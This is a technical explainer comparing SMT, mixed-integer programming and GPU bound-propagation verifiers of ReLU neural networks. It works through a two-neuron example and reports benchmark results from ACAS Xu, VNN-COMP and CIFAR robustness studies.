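# How simplex-based SMT verifiers of neural networks compare with MILP and GPU bound-propagation verifiers

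## What a neural network verifier is asked to prove

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a region of possible inputs and a rule about the outputs, and tries to determine by proof whether the network obeys the rule on every input in the region. Testing cannot establish that it does, because even a tiny region contains infinitely many real-valued inputs. Engineers want such proofs mostly where one wrong output could cause serious harm, for example in a network that tells an aircraft which way to turn. The main verifiers come from three traditions: SMT solvers built on the simplex algorithm, mixed-integer programming, and bound propagation on graphics processors (GPUs). All three take the same problem as input, and their methods have more in common than one might expect from their separate origins.

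### Queries, sat and unsat

A common rule is robustness, which requires that if the network classifies an image correctly, it gives the same classification to every image made by changing each pixel by at most some small amount ε. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes a different kind of rule for a controller that advises aircraft. If another plane is straight ahead and approaching, the network must never rate a strong left or strong right turn as its worst option.

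Write N for the network, φ for the region of inputs and ψ for the set of outputs that the rule allows. The property to prove is:

for every x in φ, N(x) is in ψ.

Verifiers work on the opposite statement:

there is an x in φ for which N(x) is not in ψ.

This opposite statement is the query. Any solution to it is a counterexample to the property, and the verifier then answers *sat* (satisfiable). If no solution exists, the answer is *unsat* (unsatisfiable), and the property holds. This convention comes from logic solvers, and VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, also follows it. Under the 2026 rules, each specification file describes a counterexample (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

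A sat answer needs only one input that breaks the rule, and anyone can check it by running it through the network. Adversarial attacks, which search directly for such an input, are often a good way to find one. But a failed attack does not imply that the property holds, as Brix and colleagues point out. An unsat answer requires showing that no input in the region breaks the rule, and most of the machinery in a verifier is there to do this.

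### A network with two neurons

Each neuron in a network takes a weighted sum of values from the layer before, adds a constant, and passes the result z through an activation function. The verifiers compared here were first developed for networks that use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The neuron is *active* when z is positive and passes through unchanged, and *inactive* when z is negative and becomes 0. ReLU is linear on each side of zero, and the difficulty of verification comes from the kink at zero. Without it, the whole network would be one linear function, and a query with linear conditions would be a linear program (LP), the problem of optimising a linear function under linear constraints, which can be solved in polynomial time.

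Two ReLUs are enough to show the difficulty. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1], and let

z₁ = x₁ + x₂

z₂ = x₁ − x₂

y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂).

The property is y ≤ 2.5, so the query is to find an input with y ≥ 2.5. (The exact negation is y > 2.5, but solvers handle non-strict inequalities more easily, and the difference doesn't matter here.) The correct answer is unsat because the maximum of y is 2. Since y is a convex function of the inputs, it reaches its maximum at a corner of the square, and it equals 2 at (1, 1) and (1, −1) and 0 at the other two corners. Checking the corners works here only because there are just four of them and both ReLUs enter with a plus sign. It doesn't work for an image network, which has thousands of inputs and weights of both signs.

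A verifier first computes the range of inputs each neuron can receive. Here z₁ and z₂ both range over [−2, 2], so each ReLU is *unstable*, meaning that it is active for some inputs in the region and inactive for others. The number of unstable neurons depends on both the region and the network. If the region is reduced to x₁ in [0.5, 1] and x₂ in [−0.5, 0.5], neither z₁ nor z₂ can fall below zero. Both ReLUs are then always active and y equals 2x₁, so the verifier doesn't need to search over ReLU cases.

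For neurons that stay unstable, the verifier replaces the ReLU with a *relaxation*: a looser set of constraints that keeps every true solution and may let in false ones. A crude relaxation says only that each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 2, which gives y ≤ 4. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, introduced a better one, which researchers now call the triangle relaxation. Let a be the output of a ReLU whose input z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. The graph of the ReLU runs flat from the point (l, 0) to the origin and then climbs to (u, u). Ehlers kept the two lower edges, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, and closed the shape with the straight line that joins the end points. That line rises by u over a distance of u − l, so

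a ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

With l = −2 and u = 2 this becomes a ≤ 2(z + 2)/4, or

a ≤ z/2 + 1.

For a single ReLU considered alone, no set of linear constraints can be tighter. Applied to both neurons of the example, the upper line gives

y = a₁ + a₂ ≤ (z₁/2 + 1) + (z₂/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

An upper bound of 3 does not rule out y ≥ 2.5, and the relaxed problem has a solution that satisfies it. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, z₁ and z₂ both equal 1. The triangle relaxation then allows a₁ = a₂ = 1.5, which gives y = 3, although the real network would output 2. This solution is spurious and shows only that the relaxation is too loose.

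The verifier therefore has to use a *case split*, which divides the query in two by fixing one ReLU as active or inactive. In one half, z₁ ≥ 0 and a₁ = z₁; in the other, z₁ ≤ 0 and a₁ = 0. Each half has one fewer nonlinear constraint. After splits on both ReLUs, at most four cases remain, and each is a linear program with no relaxation.

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind one of the leading GPU verifiers, distinguishes complete verifiers from incomplete ones. An incomplete verifier computes a bound from a relaxation and reports "unknown" if the bound is too loose. A complete verifier keeps splitting until no unstable neuron is left, so with enough time and exact arithmetic it always reaches sat or unsat. A verifier is *sound* if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may give none. A verifier that used only the triangle relaxation would be sound but incomplete.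 On the example, it would stop at y ≤ 3 and report "unknown".

### Why the worst case is hard

A network with n unstable neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive states, which is 1,024 for ten neurons and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for three hundred.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that any method that avoids the enumeration is unlikely to be fast on every query, because the problem is NP-complete. This means that a sat answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and that a polynomial-time method for the problem, which nobody has found, would yield one for every other problem with that feature.

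Katz and colleagues were right that the problem is NP-complete, but their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. To show that sat answers have short proofs, Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing the input and running it through the network, but they did not show that such an input can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is active or inactive. Fixing these phases leaves a linear program, and a linear program with a solution always has one of manageable length. The other half of the proof translates 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of short clauses, into networks. The original construction allowed inputs to take real values between those for "true" and "false". Katz and colleagues fixed this in a follow-up paper, and Sälzer and Lange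 offer a different repair.

They also show that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however, the problem can be solved in polynomial time regardless of the number of inputs. The difficulty therefore comes from choosing the ReLUs' phases. VNN-COMP uses the connection to 3-SAT to test verifiers. Its SAT ReLU benchmark consists of 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, so the organisers know the right answers in advance and can catch verifiers with bugs.

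NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and trained networks are often easier to verify. In experiments by Katz and colleagues, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often tightened the bounds enough to fix all the others as active or inactive.

### One search, three ways of bounding

A practical verifier therefore tries to check only a small fraction of the 2ⁿ cases, and the standard method is *branch-and-bound*. The verifier takes a case from a list of open cases and uses a relaxation to compute a bound for it. If the bound rules out a counterexample, the verifier discards the case and every finer case inside it. If it finds a real counterexample, it stops and answers sat. Otherwise, it splits the case on another neuron and adds both halves to the list. When the list is empty, it answers unsat.

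Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that this scheme covers Reluplex and Ehlers's solver Planet, even though both grew out of logic solving. They define a verifier by how it orders, splits and bounds cases. Reluplex and Planet both split on ReLU phases, but Planet uses the sloping upper line of the triangle as a bound, while Reluplex uses only the constant limit a ≤ u. On the two-neuron example, Planet's bound gives y ≤ 3 and Reluplex's gives y ≤ 4. The branch-and-bound description is now common ground. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes developers of rival tools, treats an SMT verifier and a GPU verifier as two instances of branch-and-bound and speeds up both with the same method for choosing splits.

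The families differ mainly in how they bound each case. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines a logical search over cases with a specialised solver for the arithmetic, a scheme called DPLL(T). The main SMT verifier is Marabou, which Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) describe in *Marabou 2.0*. It began as a re-implementation of Reluplex, runs on CPUs, and has its own linear engine based on simplex, the classic algorithm for linear programs. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) gives each unstable ReLU a variable that must be 0 or 1, and a general optimiser, usually the commercial program Gurobi, branches on those variables. Bound propagation passes linear upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer instead of solving a linear program for each case. This calculation runs well in parallel on a GPU, and the main tool that uses it is α,β-CROWN. The families overlap,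 since Marabou can call Gurobi and α,β-CROWN uses a MILP formulation for some smaller networks.

### ACAS Xu and the 2017 result

The simplex-based approach became known for its use on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Early versions of the system looked up their advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware, and the developers were exploring replacing it with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs, which describe the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to either side, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

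Before Reluplex, dedicated verifiers had handled only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, with a four-hour limit for each solver. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none of them, while Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi solved three in about a second each and ran out of time on the rest, and its logs showed that it failed whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any one query. However, all eight queries had counterexamples, so the comparison tested the solvers' ability to find a counterexample but not their ability to prove that none exists.

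The proofs came from a second experiment, on ten properties of the aircraft's behaviour. One property requires that when an intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks and timed out on the other four. Altogether, the 41 proofs took about 110 hours and 1.5 million case splits, a tiny fraction of 2³⁰⁰. Another property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice in such a situation, was false for 35 networks. The team later judged this acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice.

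ACAS Xu is still used as a benchmark. The 2026 competition included 186 queries from the same networks and properties, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. In 2017, successful proofs of the threshold property took more than two and a half hours on average.

### Where the positions part

The most visible dispute is over speed and scale. Benchmarks now include image classifiers with millions of parameters as well as the small ACAS Xu networks. Ladner and colleagues report that the best performers in the 2026 verification competition, which Marabou did not enter, were GPU tools that combine bound propagation with branch-and-bound. Advocates of the SMT design can reply that speed is useful only if the tool can express the property to be proved. VNN-LIB 1.0, the competition's older file format, could not express properties that compare two networks or two runs of the same network. Version 2.0,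 new in 2026, added support for them.

The remaining disputes are about whether a verifier's answers can be trusted. A counterexample is easy to check, but an unsat answer comes with nothing to check unless the tool also writes out a proof. Marabou can produce proof certificates in some of its modes, and the competition's organisers name mandatory unsat proofs as a long-term goal. Rounding errors can affect both kinds of answer, because fast verifiers generally compute with rounded numbers. Katz and colleagues already conceded that their safeguards against rounding error increased confidence without guaranteeing soundness. In 2026 the organisers tightened their checks on counterexamples because, under the old tolerances, one tool could prove a property, another could submit a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct.

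## The case for bound propagation on GPUs

A branch-and-bound verifier can compute a few tight bounds or many looser ones in the same amount of time. Solving a linear program for each case gives a tight bound, but LP solvers run mostly on CPUs and become slow on large networks. The developers of α,β-CROWN argue that many looser bounds are better. Computing them takes little more than matrix multiplication, which a GPU can do for thousands of cases at once. If each bound takes a thousandth of the time, the verifier can split a hundred times as often and still finish sooner.

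### Carrying a linear bound backwards

The method builds on CROWN, an algorithm from 2018. To find an upper bound on an output, CROWN starts at the last layer, where the output is a weighted sum of ReLUs, and replaces each unstable ReLU with a straight line. It uses the upper edge of the triangle relaxation for ReLUs with positive weights, which must be bounded from above, and the line αz for those with negative weights, which must be bounded from below. Here z is the ReLU's input, and the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. Each z is a weighted sum of ReLUs in the previous layer, so CROWN repeats the replacement until only the network's inputs remain.

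The result is a linear function of the inputs that is never smaller than the output. Maximizing it over a box needs no solver, because each input takes its highest value if its coefficient is positive and its lowest value if the coefficient is negative.

In the two-neuron example, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), both output weights are positive. CROWN therefore uses both upper edges and gets the same bound as the triangle relaxation, y ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3, which is too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5.

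The lines depend on l and u, the lower and upper bounds on each neuron's input. CROWN computes these intermediate bounds with the same backward pass, treating each hidden neuron as an output. A large network has far more hidden neurons than outputs, so the intermediate bounds take up most of the computation.

### Tuning the slopes and enforcing the splits

Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid line, but some give much better bounds than others. In the example, setting both slopes to 1 gives the lower bound y ≥ z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, which can be as low as −2, while setting both to 0 gives y ≥ 0, and 0 is the true minimum. α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. Engineers train neural networks with the same kind of calculation, so the verifier can use the same software and hardware.

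Case splits are harder for CROWN to use. When the verifier fixes a ReLU as active, CROWN can replace the ReLU with z itself, which removes one source of error. But the split also implies that z ≥ 0, which may exclude part of the input box, and CROWN cannot take this into account. An LP solver can simply add the inequality. Wang and colleagues found a way to do the same within bound propagation. Their method, β-CROWN, multiplies each split constraint by a number β ≥ 0 and adds it to the expression that the verifier is bounding. On the branch x ≥ 0 of the interval [−1, 1], for example, an upper bound on −x is

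−x ≤ −x + βx = (β − 1)x ≤ |β − 1|,

which is 1 with β = 0 and 0, the correct answer, with β = 1.

For the general formula, write the property as f(x) > 0, so that the verifier needs a lower bound on f. Let the input box have centre x₀ and half-width ε. On a branch with any number of splits,

f(x) ≥ max g(α, β) over 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 and β ≥ 0, where

g(α, β) = aᵀx₀ + c + (Pᵀx₀ + q)ᵀβ − ε‖a + Pβ‖₁.

Here a and c are the coefficients and the constant of CROWN's linear function. Each split neuron has one multiplier in β, and one column of P and one entry of q express its constraint in terms of the inputs. The last term, ε times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, accounts for the worst input in the box. The values of a, c, P and q depend on the slopes α. With β = 0, the formula gives CROWN's bound.

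Any permitted α and β give a valid bound, so stopping the gradient ascent early only makes the bound looser. For the same reason, a record of the multipliers could serve as a proof certificate. Wang and colleagues also proved that the best α and β give exactly the optimum of the linear program with the triangle relaxation and the split constraints, if both methods use the same intermediate bounds. β-CROWN therefore solves this linear program approximately. In the experiments, it took 20 steps of gradient ascent per bound.

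The multipliers also make the verifier complete. After several splits, the constraints of a case may contradict one another, leaving it with no inputs. CROWN alone does not detect this, and earlier GPU verifiers had to call an LP solver to find such cases. In β-CROWN, the bound for an empty case can grow without limit as β increases, so with enough steps it passes zero and the verifier discards the case.

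### Many cases in one batch

α,β-CROWN takes a batch of open cases at a time, splits each case on one neuron, and bounds all the halves together on the GPU.

Two splits settle the example. The verifier first splits on z₁:

- If z₁ is inactive, y ≤ z₂/2 + 1, which is at most 2, and the verifier discards the case.
- If z₁ is active, y ≤ z₁ + z₂/2 + 1, which still reaches 3 at the corner (1, 1), and the verifier splits again on z₂.
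  - If z₂ is active, y = z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
  - If z₂ is inactive, y = z₁ = x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2.

The search ends with three leaves, each with a bound of 2, which proves y ≤ 2.5. The multipliers stay at zero here because each maximum already lies at a point that satisfies the split constraints.

On a GPU with 24 GB of memory, Wang and colleagues used batches of 8 to 4,096 cases, depending on the network. When a network has only a few inputs, as controllers often do, the tool can cut the input box into smaller boxes instead of splitting on neurons. According to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a GPU can then process tens of thousands of boxes at once. Coarse bounds are enough on tiny boxes because each relaxation's error shrinks with the box.

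Wang and colleagues again gave up tighter bounds to process more cases when they decided how to handle intermediate bounds. β-CROWN can optimise the intermediate bounds again for every case, which can make its final bounds tighter than those of an LP solver that keeps the intermediate bounds fixed. They found this too slow, so they computed the intermediate bounds once, at the start, and afterwards updated them only for the neurons they split. The bounds were looser, but the verifier got through many more cases and was faster on most networks.

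### The 2021 experiments

Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on three small convolutional networks, Base, Wide and Deep, that classify CIFAR-10 colour photographs. They used 100 robustness properties per network and gave each verifier one hour per property. The comparison included BaBSR, the LP-based branch-and-bound method of Bunel and colleagues; MIPplanet, a mixed-integer solver customised for neural networks; and BaDNB, the strongest competing GPU verifier. The table gives the mean time per property, with timeouts counted as 3,600 seconds, and the share of properties that timed out in brackets.

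| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPplanet | 2,850 s (68%) | 2,418 s (46%) | 2,302 s (40%) |
| BaBSR | 2,368 s (36%) | 2,871 s (49%) | 2,751 s (39%) |
| BaDNB | 309 s (7%) | 166 s (4%) | 10.5 s (0%) |
| β-CROWN, one GPU | 118 s (3%) | 78 s (2%) | 5.7 s (0%) |
| β-CROWN, one CPU core | 249 s (4%) | 178 s (4%) | 47 s (0%) |

β-CROWN's mean speed-up over BaBSR ranges from 20 times on Base to about 480 times on Deep, and reached three orders of magnitude on individual properties. β-CROWN is faster because it spends much less time on each branch. On Base, BaBSR explored about 1,000 branches per property and β-CROWN about 208,000. Dividing mean time by mean branches gives roughly 2.3 seconds per branch for BaBSR and 0.6 milliseconds for β-CROWN.

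These ratios are approximate because Wang and colleagues took the other verifiers' times, measured on other machines, from earlier publications. β-CROWN was only about twice as fast as BaDNB, which also ran on a GPU. But on a single CPU core, β-CROWN was still almost ten times faster than BaBSR on Base, so the GPU was not the only reason for its speed. Tuning both sets of parameters, α and β, also helped, since tuning only one set raised the mean time on Base from 118 to about 163 seconds.

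A second experiment is better evidence for the general argument because it compares loose bounds with relaxations tighter than the triangle. Semidefinite programming gives some of the tightest relaxations available, but they are slow to solve. On one network for handwritten digits, the semidefinite verifier SDP-FO proved robustness for 43.4% of the test images and needed more than 20 hours per image. A single linear program per property, with the best intermediate bounds available, proved 14%. β-CROWN with branch-and-bound proved 70.5% in a mean time of 21 seconds, and attacks had shown that no verifier could prove more than 76.5%. β-CROWN also proved more than SDP-FO on all six CIFAR-10 networks in the comparison, though on some by only a few percentage points.

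### Tighter bounds without giving up the GPU

Verifiers that use loose bounds did not do best on every benchmark. On oval21, a set of 30 hard robustness properties from the 2021 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 11. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that a general MILP solver given α-CROWN's intermediate bounds could prove 15 and explored far fewer branches. The paper attributes the solver's success to cutting planes.

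A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear constraint that every true solution satisfies and some spurious ones violate. In the two-neuron example, the upper edges of the two triangles add up to a₁ + a₂ ≤ x₁ + 2. The real network also satisfies the stronger inequality

a₁ + a₂ ≤ x₁ + 1,

because y is convex and the inequality holds at all four corners of the input square. With this one cut, the first bound on y is 2 instead of 3, and the verifier doesn't need to split at all. The triangle relaxation misses the cut because it treats each neuron separately, whereas the cut depends on how the two neurons vary together.

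Zhang and colleagues extended bound propagation to accept any such constraint, including constraints that connect neurons in different layers or use the MILP solver's 0-or-1 variables. Each cut gets a multiplier, just as each split does. In their verifier, GCP-CROWN, a MILP solver with branching switched off searches for cuts on the CPU while the GPU runs branch-and-bound. The GPU adds new cuts as they arrive, so it never waits for the slower solver.

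GCP-CROWN solved all 300 properties on Base, Wide and Deep, with a mean time of three to four seconds on each network. On Base it needed about 2,600 branches per property, compared with β-CROWN's 208,000. On oval21 it proved 22 or 23 properties (the paper gives both figures), out of at most 27 that could be true. Tight bounds therefore seem to be worth having when they don't slow down the GPU.

MILP solvers are too slow to supply cuts for the larger benchmarks. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) introduced BICCOS, which derives cuts from the verifier's own search. If the verifier has ruled out every case in which one neuron is active and another is inactive, no counterexample can combine those two states, and a cut can exclude the combination from the remaining cases. SMT solvers learn from conflicts in much the same way.

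*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) returns to the fixed intermediate bounds. In one network with about 6,000 hidden neurons, recomputing these bounds takes 10 seconds per case, which is too long for a search with thousands of cases. But bound propagation has already produced linear inequalities that describe where in the input box a counterexample could still lie. Clip-and-Verify uses these inequalities in two ways. Suppose the box is x₁, x₂ in [0, 1], an inequality requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5, and some neuron's input is x₁ + x₂. The box alone gives that input an upper bound of 2.

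- Relaxed clipping shrinks the box to the smallest one that contains all the permitted points, here [0, 0.5] for each input. The bound falls to 1, and the bounds of all other neurons can be updated cheaply on the same smaller box.
- Complete clipping applies the inequality directly to the chosen neuron, which gives the exact bound of 0.5. With one inequality, the calculation reduces to finding the best value of a single multiplier, which the verifier can do by sorting. With several inequalities, it adjusts one multiplier at a time.

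Zhou and colleagues also tried Gurobi for the complete version, with a limit of ten simplex steps. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round, while the GPU procedure took 0.0028 seconds, making it about 880 times faster with similar accuracy.

Complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems most on a benchmark of neural controllers, from 142 million to 5.3 million, or by 96%. The total time fell much less, from 115 to 84 seconds, because each subproblem took longer. On nn4sys, a benchmark of networks used in computer systems, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but took almost twice as long overall, while relaxed clipping saved time. So whether tighter bounds are worth the extra computation still depends on the problem. Some hard problems did require complete clipping. For example, neither plain α,β-CROWN nor relaxed clipping could solve a query about the stability of a drone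 controller over a large region within a three-day limit, but complete clipping solved it in about 29 hours.

Zhou and colleagues tested the main versions on image classifiers, where the verifier splits on neurons, using the same hardware for each. The table shows how many properties each version proved. The last column shows the most that any verifier could prove, given the known counterexamples.

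| Benchmark | β-CROWN | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| cifar10-resnet | 60 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| cifar100-2024 | 119 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 135 | 138 | 144 | 157 |

The gains are real but modest on the two larger benchmarks, cifar100 and tinyimagenet, and 37 of the cifar100 properties remain open.

Other researchers have improved the search by borrowing more directly from logic solvers. The lookahead method of Davis and colleagues made α,β-CROWN 15% to 24% faster on proofs that needed branch-and-bound. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) added a SAT solver that tracks which ReLU states imply others. With it, α,β-CROWN proved more properties on all four image benchmarks, whose networks have 14 to 32 million parameters. The extra lookahead took at most 6% of the running time.

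The developers have also extended the method beyond ReLU. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists GenBaB as the component that lets α,β-CROWN branch on general nonlinear functions. A smooth function has no obvious place to split, as a ReLU does at zero, so the verifier picks a point s and considers z ≤ s and z ≥ s separately. A straight line fits the function more closely on each side than over the whole range. Because splitting never makes a smooth function exactly linear, the verifier is hard to make complete for such networks. On a small vision transformer with 76,000 parameters, α,β-CROWN proved 59% of the properties. Clipping raised this to 61% and halved the mean time to 11 seconds.

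### Memory, tuning and unsolved cases

The method depends on having a GPU with enough memory to hold the bounds for a whole batch, so batches become smaller as networks grow. The 2021 experiments used a batch size of 4,096 for small convolutional networks but only 8 for a residual network, which left far less work to do in parallel. The search also has to stop if the list of open cases exceeds the available memory. The method can run on a CPU, but more slowly. On Deep, the mean time rose from 5.7 seconds on the GPU to 47 seconds on one CPU core and 44 seconds on 16 cores. Wang and colleagues suspected that the underlying software made poor use of the extra cores.

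The tool also has many settings. Wang and colleagues chose a batch size for each network, and the results on nn4sys show that the best form of clipping varies too. For the 2025 and 2026 competitions, the team released special versions of α,β-CROWN and advised using them only to reproduce the competition results. A new user with an unfamiliar network may therefore get slower results than the published ones. The developers of NeuralSAT, another GPU verifier, advertise it as needing no tuning, and the 2026 organisers want to reduce tuning in future competitions.

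Some queries remain unsolved even with a good GPU. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) concludes from recent work that hard properties often cannot be settled with a reasonable amount of computing. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed a benchmark of such properties for the 2026 competition, measured how common they are. He ran α,β-CROWN in its standard configuration on 10,000 test images for each of six image classifiers trained to make robustness easier to prove. Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, or 5%, were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds.

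The timeout rate varied from 1.3% to 14.3%, and at the upper end it is high enough to affect conclusions about the networks. A wide CIFAR-10 network had the most timeouts. α,β-CROWN proved it robust on 60.3% of the images, and if all the undecided cases are robust, the true figure is 74.6%. For a narrower network with the same ε, the range is 66.0% to 72.6%. Because the two ranges overlap, we can't tell from these results which network is more robust.

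## The case for mixed-integer programming

GPU verifiers are fast because they use loose bounds and split often. In mixed-integer programming, the developer writes the whole query as one optimisation problem and passes it to a general solver such as Gurobi. The solver takes longer on each case, but it benefits from decades of engineering, including routines that simplify the problem, add cuts and choose branches. On small and medium networks, a verification team may struggle to write a better search. The solver also finds an exact optimum, so it can compute the smallest change to an image that causes a wrong answer, whereas most verifiers only determine whether a change of a given size can cause one.

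### Four inequalities for each ReLU

As before, let a be the output of an unstable ReLU whose input z lies between l and u. A MILP represents the ReLU with an extra variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

a ≥ 0

a ≥ z

a ≤ uδ

a ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

If δ = 1, the last inequality becomes a ≤ z. Together with a ≥ z this gives a = z, and z can't be negative because a isn't, so the neuron is active. If δ = 0, the third inequality gives a = 0, and the second then gives z ≤ 0, so the neuron is inactive. The problem needs one δ for each unstable neuron and none for the others.

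The solver first lets each δ take any value from 0 to 1, which makes the problem a linear program, and then branches on any δ that comes out fractional. In the two-neuron example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper limits on a are a ≤ 2δ and a ≤ z + 2 − 2δ. Adding them eliminates δ and gives a ≤ z/2 + 1, the upper edge of the triangle relaxation. The bound before branching is therefore y ≤ 3, the same as CROWN's.

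Now suppose that a careless modeller skips the bounds and uses −10 and 10 for every neuron. The encoding is still correct, because z never leaves that range, but the same addition gives a ≤ z/2 + 5, and

y = a₁ + a₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 10 = x₁ + 10 ≤ 11.

The search also gets longer. With ±10, the bound for the case where the first neuron is inactive is 6 instead of 2, and the solver has to split again.

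Constants that are too small are worse, because they make the answer wrong. With constants of −0.5 and 0.5, the inequalities exclude every input that takes z₁ or z₂ outside that range. On the remaining inputs, y is at most 1, so the solver would wrongly conclude that y ≤ 1.5, although y equals 2 at (1, 1). The bounds have to be both safe and tight, so MILP verifiers do a lot of computation to find them before the search starts.

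Even the best l and u don't capture how z depends on the neuron's inputs. In the example, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and x₁ is at most 1, so a₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ whether the neuron is active or not. Similarly, a₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding the two gives y ≤ 2, which proves the property without branching. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2019) presents an encoding that captures all such inequalities with only one 0-or-1 variable per ReLU. The number of inequalities grows exponentially, so in practice a solver can add only some of them.

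### MIPVerify

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, introduced MIPVerify, which became the standard MILP verifier. One of its tasks was to find the smallest harmful perturbation of an image x. The solver minimises t under the ReLU constraints, with two further conditions: no pixel changes by more than t, and the network misclassifies the result. In the two-neuron example, the smallest change to the input (0, 0) that raises y to 1.5 is exactly 0.75, because y can't exceed 2t when both inputs lie between −t and t. A verifier that answers only sat or unsat would have to close in on 0.75 by trying one value of ε after another. (The MILP answer is exact only up to rounding error, and Gurobi has sometimes wrongly reported a problem as infeasible.)

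On this task, MIPVerify was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. The comparison used small handwritten-digit classifiers, and Tjeng and colleagues took Reluplex's times from an earlier paper. The task also suited MILP because it is an optimisation problem.

The comparison with earlier MILP verifiers is more informative because it shows where the speed came from. None of those tools had public code, so Tjeng and colleagues removed three features from their own verifier, one at a time:

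- Separate bounds: MIPVerify uses l and u as they are, while most earlier tools replaced both with the larger of the two in size. For a neuron with l = −0.1 and u = 5, the relaxation with separate bounds allows an output of at most 0.1 when z = 0. With a single constant of 5, it allows 2.5.
- Restricted region: MIPVerify computes the bounds for the small region around the image in question, not for all possible images.
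- Progressive tightening: it starts with interval arithmetic, which is fast and crude, and solves linear programs only for neurons that still look unstable.

The table gives the mean time per image for a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs and ε = 0.1.

| Version | Computing bounds | Solving the MILP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three features | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s |
| No progressive tightening | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.77 s |
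| No restricted region | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 57.96 s |
| No separate bounds | 4,465 s | 133 s | 4,598 s |

The third row excludes about an hour of computation that the verifier does once for all images. Separate bounds made by far the largest difference, but one earlier tool already had them. Tjeng and colleagues expected at least a tenfold gain over that tool, mainly from the restricted region. With all three features, the solver settled more than 95% of the images without branching.

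This made it possible to test a classifier completely. MIPVerify checked all 10,000 test images for the same network in about ten hours on eight CPUs and found that exactly 4.38% were misclassified or could be made so. Earlier results had only placed the figure between 4.11%, found by a strong attack, and 5.82%, the best proven upper bound.

The largest network in the experiments had 107,496 ReLUs, and the solver reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the images. This is weak evidence that MILP scales, because on average only 1,906 of those ReLUs were unstable. The training method had made the network easy to verify but greatly reduced its accuracy, and it misclassified 73% of unaltered test images. A digit classifier with only 500 ReLUs, about 298 of them unstable, was much harder to verify, and the solver ran out of time on 16% of the images. Training also mattered more than size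 in another comparison, where two networks with the same architecture had 121 and 546 unstable neurons and took 3.5 and 136 seconds per image.

### MILP inside other verifiers

MIPVerify spent nearly all its time computing bounds, which GPUs do well. α,β-CROWN therefore uses α-CROWN to find the bounds l and u for each neuron, then gives Gurobi the encoded problem. This combination beat branch-and-bound alone on oval21, and according to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 version of α,β-CROWN still uses it for smaller networks. Zhang and colleagues, who include the main developers of α,β-CROWN, acknowledged that leading verifiers time out on some hard queries that a general MILP solver finishes fairly quickly, sometimes without branching.

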